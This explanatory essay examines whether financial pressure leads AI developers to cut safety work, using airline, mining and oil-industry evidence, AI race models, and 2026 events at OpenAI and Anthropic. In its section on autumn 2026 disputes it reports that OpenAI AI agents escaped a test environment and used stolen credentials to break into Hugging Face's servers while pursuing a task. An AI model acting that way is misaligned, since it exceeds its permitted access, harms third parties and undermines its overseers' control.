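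The argument is plausible, but a company with a lot to lose from a pause would find it attractive whether or not it was right. Anthropic's fixed purchase commitments, excluding leases, almost quintupled in the first half of 2026, and it would have to pay for much of the computing power they cover even during a pause. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for changing the policy, and nothing published so far shows that it was one.

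### The disputes of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told the reason concerned how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said he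 had removed sensitive details from the material he shared.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

Losing three researchers would barely change OpenAI's budget. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that the researchers' larger concern, in an open letter to the company's safety committees, was that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, the dismissals could make OpenAI less safe even if its safety spending didn't fall.

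David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected in particular to the company's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

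Robinson complained about OpenAI's culture and how quickly it released models, which a larger safety budget wouldn't necessarily change. His account is consistent with the earlier reports of hurried testing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI hurried because it needed money.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations in November with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees thought the companies' most powerful unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic had listed on the stock market five days before the article appeared.

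These employees were mostly predicting what executives would do. At the time, both companies were still keeping the models from the public. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that a model kept inside the company is not necessarily safe. The Hugging Face incident supports that point because it began in a test environment.

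### Delays and new safeguards

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that financial pressure doesn't always reduce safety work. On 7 August 2026 the company said it would slow Astra's development because the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. It told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

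Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that some research involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold longer, until it could meet stricter security standards. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, it rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and said it would need stronger safeguards before release. The assessment took more than three weeks, while some testers had a few days to assess o3.

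OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful. Its framework required it to stop and improve its safeguards once a model reached the Critical level. The Hugging Face incident had also embarrassed it, and a second one might have driven away customers or brought stricter regulation. OpenAI said the measures were not a direct reaction to that incident but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that accidents prompt airlines to invest more in safety.

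OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework that had required the pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the decision to Astra nearing the Critical level. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a broader effort to tighten its standards. One useful test of the new version will be whether it would still have required OpenAI to stop work on Astra.

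In August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But both companies had slowed some releases or offered models to selected partners first. A restricted release may cost a company little if it can't meet demand for its products, because it can sell the same computing power to users of its other models. Restrictions are therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than a pause in training.

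Outside assessments don't suggest a general decline either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised OpenAI's overall safety grade from D+ in December 2024 to C+ a year later, and Anthropic's from C to C+. These grades depend partly on openness, so a developer can raise its grade by publishing more without spending more on safety.

### Was money the reason?

| Event | The developer's finances at the time |
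|---|---|
| OpenAI gives Superalignment little computing power, 2023–24 | Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion |
| OpenAI shortens testing and adds its clause about rivals, April 2025 | It had just announced a funding round of up to $40 billion |
| Anthropic gives up its promise to pause, February 2026 | It had just raised $30 billion, but was losing money and signing much larger contracts |
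| OpenAI splits up its preparedness work, July 2026 | It had lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter and was planning to list |
| OpenAI pauses training and delays Astra, August 2026 | It lost $13.5 billion in the third quarter |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, about the end of September 2026 | Its revenue growth was about to stall |

A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for the changes in the first three rows, because they happened when the companies could raise money easily. The most expensive safety measure in the table came during OpenAI's largest quarterly loss of the year.

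Large investments can also create pressure, because investors who pay a high price expect fast growth. But if both scarce and plentiful money count as financial pressure, the theory can explain any cut in safety work and so can't be tested. A fairer test is whether developers behave differently when their finances differ. Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report only weeks later. If Google hurried despite its profits, competition explains the haste better than a need for cash does.

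Competition and financial pressure are hard to separate, however, because a developer that loses customers to a rival also loses the revenue it needs to pay for computing power. OpenAI made the competitive part of this argument in November 2026, saying that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before they go beyond agreed limits.

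Google could probably withstand having the second-best model for six months. The same six months could make the next funding round much harder for OpenAI, whose binding contracts average 2.8 times its annualized revenue. Financial pressure may therefore matter mainly because it makes a developer respond more strongly to its rivals. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would be difficult with so few companies. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which has had more public departures and leaks than its rivals. Much less is known about safety work at Meta and xAI.

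OpenAI's stalled revenue and slow funding round provide a better chance to see whether financial pressure leads developers to cut safety work. If OpenAI now shortens its tests, drops the new monitoring or loosens its framework while Google does none of these, financial pressure will be a much more likely explanation than it was for the earlier changes.

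## Does the evidence from other industries apply to AI developers?

The older studies give some reason to expect AI developers to become less safe under financial pressure, but they can't show by how much. Several features of AI development probably make the problem worse than it is in aviation or manufacturing. However, an AI developer that runs short of money may build a less capable model, which could also be less dangerous, whereas an airline in the same position still flies the same kind of aircraft.

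### Size and regulation

Rose found the clearest link between profits and accidents at small airlines, and the leading AI developers are not small. But Rose's group of large airlines contained only six companies, and the likely reasons profits mattered less to their safety mostly don't apply to AI. One is that a large airline makes so many flights that its accident record measures its risk fairly precisely, which makes it easier for the FAA to supervise. AI developers do share large airlines' easier access to money, although OpenAI's slow funding round suggests that this access has limits.

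The rules for AI developers are also looser. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. It also reserves no computing power for safety research.

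Some of the rules for AI developers are binding, such as SB 53, a Californian AI law. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes one framework for complying with that law and a separate voluntary policy that can go further. A developer under financial pressure could weaken its voluntary policy without breaking any binding rules. An airline has less room to cut safety spending, because the FAA sets minimum standards for maintenance and crews. The worry that financial pressure could erode safety investment is therefore stronger for AI developers than their size alone would suggest.

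### Late warnings

Plane crashes are hard to hide, so airlines and their regulators learn of the worst failures at once, but an AI developer may not learn of a weakness in a model until somebody exploits it months after release.

Experience may also help AI developers less than it helps airlines. In Rose's data, an extra 2.5 billion miles of flying was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents. But airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. Some of what developers learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

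A good safety record could be especially misleading if the danger grows quickly. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. On those numbers, the chance of a catastrophe is 29% in the first 15 months and, if none occurs, 65% in the last three. A developer could cut its safety work at the start and see no harm for more than a year.

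AI developers can attack a copy of a model millions of times before releasing it, an advantage over airlines, which can't destroy thousands of aircraft to find their faults. This testing makes up for some of the missing accident data, but only for dangers that the testers think to look for. On balance, slow feedback strengthens the concern that financial pressure could erode safety investment, because managers who cut safety spending too far would have little evidence that they had.

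### Harm that no company could pay for

Savage argues that even without regulators, an airline that has to pay for its crashes should not let safety fall below the level that minimizes its own costs, because its total costs would rise and it would attract fewer passengers. That level is lower if the airline could never pay for the damage.

The worst accidents that people fear from AI would cost more than any company is worth, so limited liability weakens even a rich developer's incentive to prevent them. Losses also start to reduce safety spending sooner. In the earlier example, they did so only once the firm was worth less than the $2 billion of harm it could cause. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, a developer worth $1 trillion is already below that threshold.

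This strengthens the worry, but it also means relieving the financial pressure would solve only part of the problem. The people who run AI companies also have a non-financial incentive to avoid a global catastrophe, since they would suffer in it along with everyone else and limited liability would not protect them.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work makes a product better. Businesses won't buy a programming agent that deletes their files, so a developer has a commercial reason to make its agents follow instructions, even when money is short. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. In such markets, a developer may face little trade-off between safety and performance.

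Customers have less reason to pay for other kinds of safety work. A company that uses a model to write contracts gains nothing from tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a developer had to save money, it would probably protect the safety work that helps sell its product and cut the rest. The overlap between safety work and what customers want is therefore more reassuring about everyday failures than about catastrophes.

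### Competition for chips

Safety research needs many of the same chips as the products that bring in revenue. Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users.

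Safety research competes for chips with both paying customers and a developer's other work. Suppose that out of every 100 chips, 27 serve customers, 4 do safety research and 69 do everything else. These figures are roughly consistent with Anthropic's accounts and its estimate that safety used 6% of research computing. Doubling the safety research would take 15% of the chips that serve customers or 6% of the others. A developer short of cash would not want to take chips from customers, because those chips bring in revenue, but taking them from other work would slow its next model. Gan infers that Anthropic already values research above the revenue the same chips could earn, since it keeps them in research while customers are asking for more capacity.

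An airline faces a similar choice between safety and revenue when it grounds an aircraft for maintenance, but it can often do the work overnight, when few passengers fly. AI developers have found uses for nearly all their chips, so they have little idle capacity for safety work. While chips are scarce, this strengthens the worry that financial pressure could erode safety investment.

Safety research may be cheaper for a developer that is short of money because it has lost customers than for one that is short of money because it is expanding. If customers left and a developer still had to pay for computing power it had ordered, it could use the idle chips for safety research at little extra cost, unless it could rent them to someone else.

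### Why the numbers don't carry over

Applying an equation from another industry to an AI developer would mean using figures like OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion and the operating margin was −135%.

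Rose's basic estimate for the effect of operating margin was −0.969. Compared with a company that breaks even, OpenAI's accident rate would therefore be higher by a factor of

exp(−0.969 × −1.35) = exp(1.31) ≈ 3.7

The answer changes enormously with the choice of estimate.

| Estimate from Rose's basic model | Effect of margin | Accident rate at −135%, relative to breaking even |
|---|---|---|
| All airlines | −0.969 | 3.7 times |
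| All airlines, two standard errors lower | −2.043 | 16 times |
| All airlines, two standard errors higher | +0.105 | 0.9 times |
| Small airlines | −2.282 | 22 times |
| Large airlines | +0.017 | 0.98 times |

These figures can't be extrapolated to OpenAI. One standard deviation of operating margin in Rose's data was 7.6 percentage points, so a margin of −135% is about 18 standard deviations below zero. Rose's data can't show whether the relationship has the same shape at losses that large, because an airline losing that much would soon stop flying.

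The equation also implies that OpenAI became much safer between the second and third quarters. Its second-quarter margin of about −184% gives an accident rate 5.9 times the rate at break-even. In the third quarter the multiple fell to 3.7, even though OpenAI lost more money, because its revenue grew faster than its loss.

A loss also means something different at an AI developer. An airline usually loses money because its flights don't cover their costs. Much of OpenAI's loss comes from developing future models, so it could shrink the loss quickly by training fewer of them. Margins are hard to compare even between AI developers. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, which makes OpenAI's margin look worse.

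Finally, Rose's equation predicts accidents per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. It could be a question from a user, a day's work by an agent or the release of a model. Cohn and Wardlaw's measure, injuries per hundred workers, has the same problem. The direction of the effect might still carry over, and perhaps also the finding that ordinary changes in a firm's finances usually have small effects.

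### Would less money only slow AI down?

More capable models take more computing power to train, which costs more money. If investors became less willing to fund that training, developers might train smaller models or train them later, and safety researchers would have more time to prepare for each advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for superintelligence would shorten the time for alignment work and divert resources from safety research. Plentiful funding can make such a race possible. Deaths in Chinese coal mines also rose when coal prices were high, perhaps because mining sped up.

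Gan's assumptions allow a rough calculation. The first is that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, so half the power gives 71% of the speed. The second is that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of the developer's computing power. The table uses the amount of computing power safety receives instead of its share.

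| Computing power left for capability | Computing power left for safety | Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Safety progress per step in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 85% | 121% |
| 50% | 17% | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 71% | 50% | 71% |

If a shortage of money halved both kinds of research, developers would be better prepared at each stage than before. They could cut the computing power for safety by 83% before they lost this advantage. But this result depends on how much safety research can do without computing power, which nobody has measured. If progress in safety were proportional to the computing power it uses, halving both kinds of research would leave developers 29% less prepared at each stage.

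Going slower also exposes people to each generation of dangerous models for longer, so delay reduces the total danger only if safety researchers make good enough use of the extra time.

In Gan's model of three competing developers, speed affects the chance of catastrophe more than safety budgets do. Raising each developer's safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25% lowers that chance from 75% to 54%. If all three slow down together, stretching the timeline from 18 months to 69, it falls to 4%. If the model is even roughly right, a shortage of money that slowed the whole industry could reduce the risk more than the accompanying safety cuts increased it. But if only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears.

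Jensen and colleagues show that even an industry-wide shortage could go either way. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, *α* and *β* measure how effectively computing power improves safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. When *α* and *β* are both ½, doubling the computing power used for both safety and performance lowers safety by 29% if *θ* is 2, because the more capable model is so much harder to control, but raises it by 19% if *θ* is ½.

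Jensen and colleagues found that when identical developers compete, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. *θ* may be low where customers insist on safety, in which case scarce money would be harmful. It could be high for the most dangerous abilities. But the model covers only the price of computing power, so its developers can't run out of cash, take on debt or leave the market.

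### A race without budgets

The best-known model of an AI race leaves out money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

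A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams compete and none of them knows how capable anyone is. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won 1 time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

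*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows anyone's capability | Every team knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both increase the danger. Knowing each other's capabilities also increases it, because two teams that know they are close in capability will both skimp on safety.

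The model contains no budgets, loans or investors. A team's capability comes from luck, precautions only slow it down, and no team can go bankrupt. But money could still affect the outcome by changing who is ahead and by how much. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 60%. If financial trouble lowers the leader's capability to 0.7, the chance rises to 80%. If the runner-up's falls to 0.3 instead, the chance drops to 40%, and if both fall by 0.2, it stays at 60%.

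Debt could also raise *e*. If a nearly insolvent developer loses the race, its shares may become worthless, as they would after a disaster. Its owners would then have a financial enmity close to 1, even if they had nothing against the winner.

A developer that might run out of money also has more reason to hurry. In Gan's race, a developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, out of a total of 1.39. If it also had a 2% chance each month of failing before it finished, that 2% would be added to its monthly discount rate. The threshold would rise by three times as much, to about 0.14, because each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The developer would then refuse some delays it would otherwise have accepted, though it might still have to slow down if it couldn't pay for the chips.

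*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from a two-player game. The paper tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. A game can't show how a company with a board, lawyers and thousands of employees would behave, but the result fits the idea that a shortage of money is most dangerous when it makes one developer fall behind.

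Whether less money makes AI more dangerous or only slower therefore probably depends on how many developers are short of it. A shortage across the industry would slow everyone, and might reduce the danger unless developers cut safety much more than everything else. A shortage at one developer does little to slow its rivals and gives that developer a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. OpenAI's difficulties in late 2026 look more like the second case, since Anthropic has just raised a lot of money and Google can fund AI from its advertising profits.

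### If a developer went bankrupt

None of the companies that train the most capable models has gone bankrupt, so nobody knows what would happen to the models if one did. A bankrupt airline's aircraft can't hurt passengers once they are parked, but a model's weights remain usable after the company closes. Someone has to keep them secure, even if the company has no revenue to pay for it.

A forced sale could make the model's weights harder to protect, because buyers would want to examine the model before bidding and more people might get access to it. Creditors would want the highest price, and the highest bidder might not be the most careful one. The buyer also wouldn't have to keep the old owner's voluntary safety policy.

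A bankrupt developer might keep serving customers for revenue, and its managers could switch off costly monitoring to save money. Closing the service would be safer than running it unmonitored, but would end the revenue that creditors hoped to collect.

Staff might leave even before a bankruptcy. OpenAI's $2.6 billion of pay in shares equaled about 25% of its third-quarter revenue. If the shares lost most of their value, the company would have to offer more cash when it had the least, or lose people to its rivals. Safety researchers who moved to another developer could continue their work there, but fewer people at the old company would understand how the safeguards on its models worked.

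However, bankruptcy might not be disastrous for safety. US airlines lost fewer bags in Chapter 11 than when they were struggling to avoid it. A large cloud company with the money and security staff to protect the model weights might buy the developer. The sale could also remove a competitor. In the race model, when enmity and *μ* are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of a disaster from 67% to 50%.

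If AI developers resemble airlines in this respect, the most dangerous time would be the months before a bankruptcy, when managers are still trying to save the company and putting off any payment helps.

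## What could protect safety spending when money is short?

Several measures make it harder or more expensive for a firm to cut safety when it needs cash. The best evidence is for compulsory insurance and for protecting workers who speak up, but it comes from oil drilling and ordinary workplaces rather than AI developers. The most direct approach is in aviation, where American regulators treat financial trouble as a reason to inspect an airline more closely.

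### Checking an airline's finances

A new American airline needs a safety certificate from the FAA and a separate economic licence from the Department of Transportation. For the licence, officials examine the managers' experience, the company's record of obeying the law, and whether it has enough money or a verifiable plan to raise it, according to the department's *U.S. Air Carriers*. Groff explains that the money must cover startup costs and a quarter of the first year's operating expenses. An airline that expects to spend $10 million before its first flight and $80 million in its first year would need $30 million.

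The airline must remain financially fit and promptly tell the department if it files for bankruptcy. But the department has no inspectors, and it reviews established airlines only every three or four years unless something important changes. It relies on the FAA to tell it whether an airline is safe, and the FAA depends on the department to verify the airline's finances.

FAA guidance divides the warning signs into three kinds. Stressors are events that could put an airline under pressure, such as new competition on an important route. Leading indicators, such as high staff turnover, suggest that the airline may soon have too little money for the flights it operates. Lagging indicators, such as unpaid bills, appear only after money has run short. Inspectors who notice any of these should consider inspecting the airline more.

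In 2006 the FAA added a scoring tool for inspectors, with financial stability as one of its categories. Inspectors check whether the airline is postponing discretionary spending such as training, selling assets or losing valuable suppliers. An airline gets 1 or 2 points out of 10 if it is doing all three, and at least 8 if it is doing none. Inspectors must start a formal risk review if the total across all categories is low. The tool is unusual because it includes a direct check for spending cuts, which most researchers have been unable to observe.

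### What the auditors found

The system has worked poorly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined five large airlines that had suffered record losses. Between 2001 and 2003 they shed 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities. Inspectors increased their checks only at the three that were bankrupt or close to it. That may be too late, since Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines' service got worse before bankruptcy and recovered during it.

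Inspectors also skipped 26% of the inspections they had planned at the five airlines, and more than half of the skipped inspections were in areas where they had already identified risks. At five of the ten airlines in the wider audit, inspectors were reluctant to record new risks because doing so would create more inspections than they could complete. The FAA also did not treat it as a risk when one low-cost airline increased its flights by 59% while cutting its mechanics by 14%.

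Twelve years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes* found that inspectors hesitated to use the financial tool because they lacked the knowledge or information to judge an airline's finances. The Hill's *Federal oversight of booming regional airlines lacking, investigation finds* reports that the tool's instructions also wrongly told inspectors to add up nine scores instead of ten, which could make a struggling airline look healthier than it was. Officials did not know how the FAA had chosen the indicators.

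Republic Airways, a regional airline, went bankrupt in 2016 after a steep fall in its share price, a shortage of pilots and a lawsuit from a larger airline it flew for. According to the finance magazine CFO, inspectors knew about some of these problems but did not think the problems made the airline more dangerous. The inspectors changed little after the bankruptcy, for the same reason.

They may have been right about Republic. Regional airlines had gone without a major accident since 2009, and finances are a weak guide to the safety of any one airline. The FAA once kept a list of distressed airlines, but Groff reports that it couldn't defend the ratings. The FAA revised the scoring tool in 2020, but that could not solve its shortage of inspectors. Newsday describes a recent audit which found that FAA staff sometimes inspected United Airlines remotely because the agency lacked people or travel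 money. Oversight of a company that is short of money can fail because the regulator is short of money too.

Other countries also use an airline's finances as a trigger for extra safety checks. India's aviation regulator audited the budget airline SpiceJet after reports of cancelled flights and financial trouble, and three weeks later ordered more spot checks and night inspections, according to Gulf Business' *India’s aviation watchdog puts SpiceJet under enhanced surveillance*. It had also increased its checks on the airline in 2022 and 2023. None of these audits measured whether the extra inspections prevented accidents.

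### Money set aside in advance

A firm can't cut safety spending later if it has already put the money out of its own reach. American nuclear plant owners must put money for dismantling a plant into a trust outside their control, usually while the plant is still earning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks the balances at least every two years. Pacific Gas and Electric has been through bankruptcy twice since 2001 and kept the fund for its Diablo Canyon plant both times. But the trusts own shares and bonds, which can lose value. In 2009, after the stock market crash, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls.

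A reserve will also fall short if the costs it must cover are underestimated. Oil companies post bonds to guarantee that they will plug their old wells. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, examined large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020. The drillers among them had bonds worth $281 million, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they themselves expected to owe for environmental damage. The report also cites a possible cost of $10.3 billion for the 57,000 wells involved, or about $180,000 a well. That is the top of the range of typical costs in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. At the bottom of that range, $20,000 a well, the total would be $1.1 billion, still four times the value of the bonds.

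A company can also sell an asset and pass the duties attached to it to the buyer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells are often sold to low-revenue firms. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

An AI developer could set up a trust to pay for guarding its model weights if it shuts down. If security and monitoring cost $200 million a year for three years, the trust would need about $600 million. A developer could afford that after a successful funding round but perhaps not a year before bankruptcy, so a regulator would have to require the payment early. The trust would not stop the developer from shortening its safety tests while it is still operating.

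### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a safety cut expensive immediately. Suppose a firm pays $40 million a year for cover, and its insurer would charge $60 million if the firm stopped a $10 million testing programme. Cutting the tests would then cost the firm a net $10 million in the first year, even without an accident.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to carry insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then did substantially less environmental harm. Their violations of water protection rules fell, while those of large firms hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Shavell's theory predicts this, because small firms had been able to leave the largest bills unpaid. Only part of the improvement came from safer drilling. Many small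 firms also produced less, and those with the worst records left the business.

Insurance can also make a firm careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to offset this carelessness, for example by inspecting firms, refusing to cover dangerous ones or paying for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

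Insurance may not help when a firm is short of money. Trout discusses two economists, Evans and Gilpatric, who would prefer to make firms hold a minimum amount of assets. He objects that a higher minimum would bring more firms close to being shut down. Insurance would replace a large, uncertain future cost with small, regular ones, but Trout accepts that the premiums could become a heavy burden. He expects insurers to guarantee a minimum level of safety at struggling firms, not the ideal level.

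A developer short of cash would also look for the cheapest policy, and insurers competing for its business might not scrutinise it closely. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks only, preferably owned by the developers it covers. A developer could not meet the insurance requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as its model. It proposes that an AI developer should be liable for a catastrophe however careful it was, that victims should be able to claim only from the developer, and that the law should cap the developer's total liability. The cap would be well above what the developer could pay without insurance, but it would leave the worst outcomes uninsured, and limited liability weakens incentives most for those outcomes.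 The nuclear model was also flawed because, as Trout notes, the government charged plants essentially flat fees for its part of the cover, so operators saved nothing on those fees by making a plant safer.

### Fixed budget shares and disclosure

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their budgets on assessing and reducing risks, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. Anthropic's estimate of 6% is much lower, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic's covers only research computing.

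Reserving a fixed share of the research budget for safety stops managers from cutting safety first, but safety spending still falls when the budget does. If the budget falls from $9 billion to $6 billion, a one-third share falls from $3 billion to $2 billion. A minimum in dollars would hold up better, but it would soon become trivial at a company that doubled in size every year. Either rule also encourages companies to relabel other research as safety work, because much research makes models both safer and more useful.

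The US Human Genome Project set aside 3% of its budget, and later 5%, for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This reliably paid for the research, but such work is easier to separate from the rest of a genetics budget than safety is from AI development. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research shows the risk of committing a share without agreeing how to calculate it or having an outsider check it.

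Disclosure rules let a company decide how much to spend on safety but let others see the amount. Since 2010, US law has required listed mining companies to include their safety violations and injuries in their reports to investors. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes research that compared these companies' mines with those of companies not covered by the rule. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the safety improvements came at the expense of output. The same safety records were already public elsewhere, so the improvements must have come from investors now reading them.

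It is less clear that investors cared. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that share prices did not react when coal companies disclosed safety incidents, and usually did not react to a single death. Managers may have acted because they expected embarrassment. The mining rule covers injuries and violations, not spending. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI developers could become safer and save money by documenting how they manage risk. But nobody has tested whether a developer that had to publish its safety budget would protect it.

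### Loan terms

Lenders can make safety spending a condition of a loan. Companies that lease aircraft to airlines often collect a payment for every hour flown and return it when the airline pays for an overhaul. An airline that skips the overhaul doesn't get the money back, so it saves much less. The arrangement protects the value of the aircraft, but it is unclear whether it also reduces accidents. It also depends on the airline continuing to pay, and SpiceJet's lessors had to go to court over unpaid bills.

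Without a specific requirement of this kind, giving lenders more power could make matters worse, as Chatterjee and colleagues' results on broken covenants suggest. Loan terms would also affect AI developers only indirectly, because landlords and chip owners do most of the borrowing for the developers' data centres.

### Protection for staff who report cuts

Employees often learn of a cut long before a regulator could. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines American states that barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. It finds that injuries fell substantially, and that these protections explain 14% of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos and colleagues) compares workplaces of the same company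 in different states, and finds that injuries fell where a state had adopted a law against lawsuits meant to silence critics.

These laws protect the person who gives a warning but do not require anyone to act on the warning. Staff at Chalk's and TD Bank warned their managers for years. Budget cuts are also usually legal, so a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct may not cover someone who reveals a cut.

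California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Employees outside safety roles have less protection. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who reported a one-third cut to the testing budget would still have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the cut created such a danger.

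### Who can overrule the investors?

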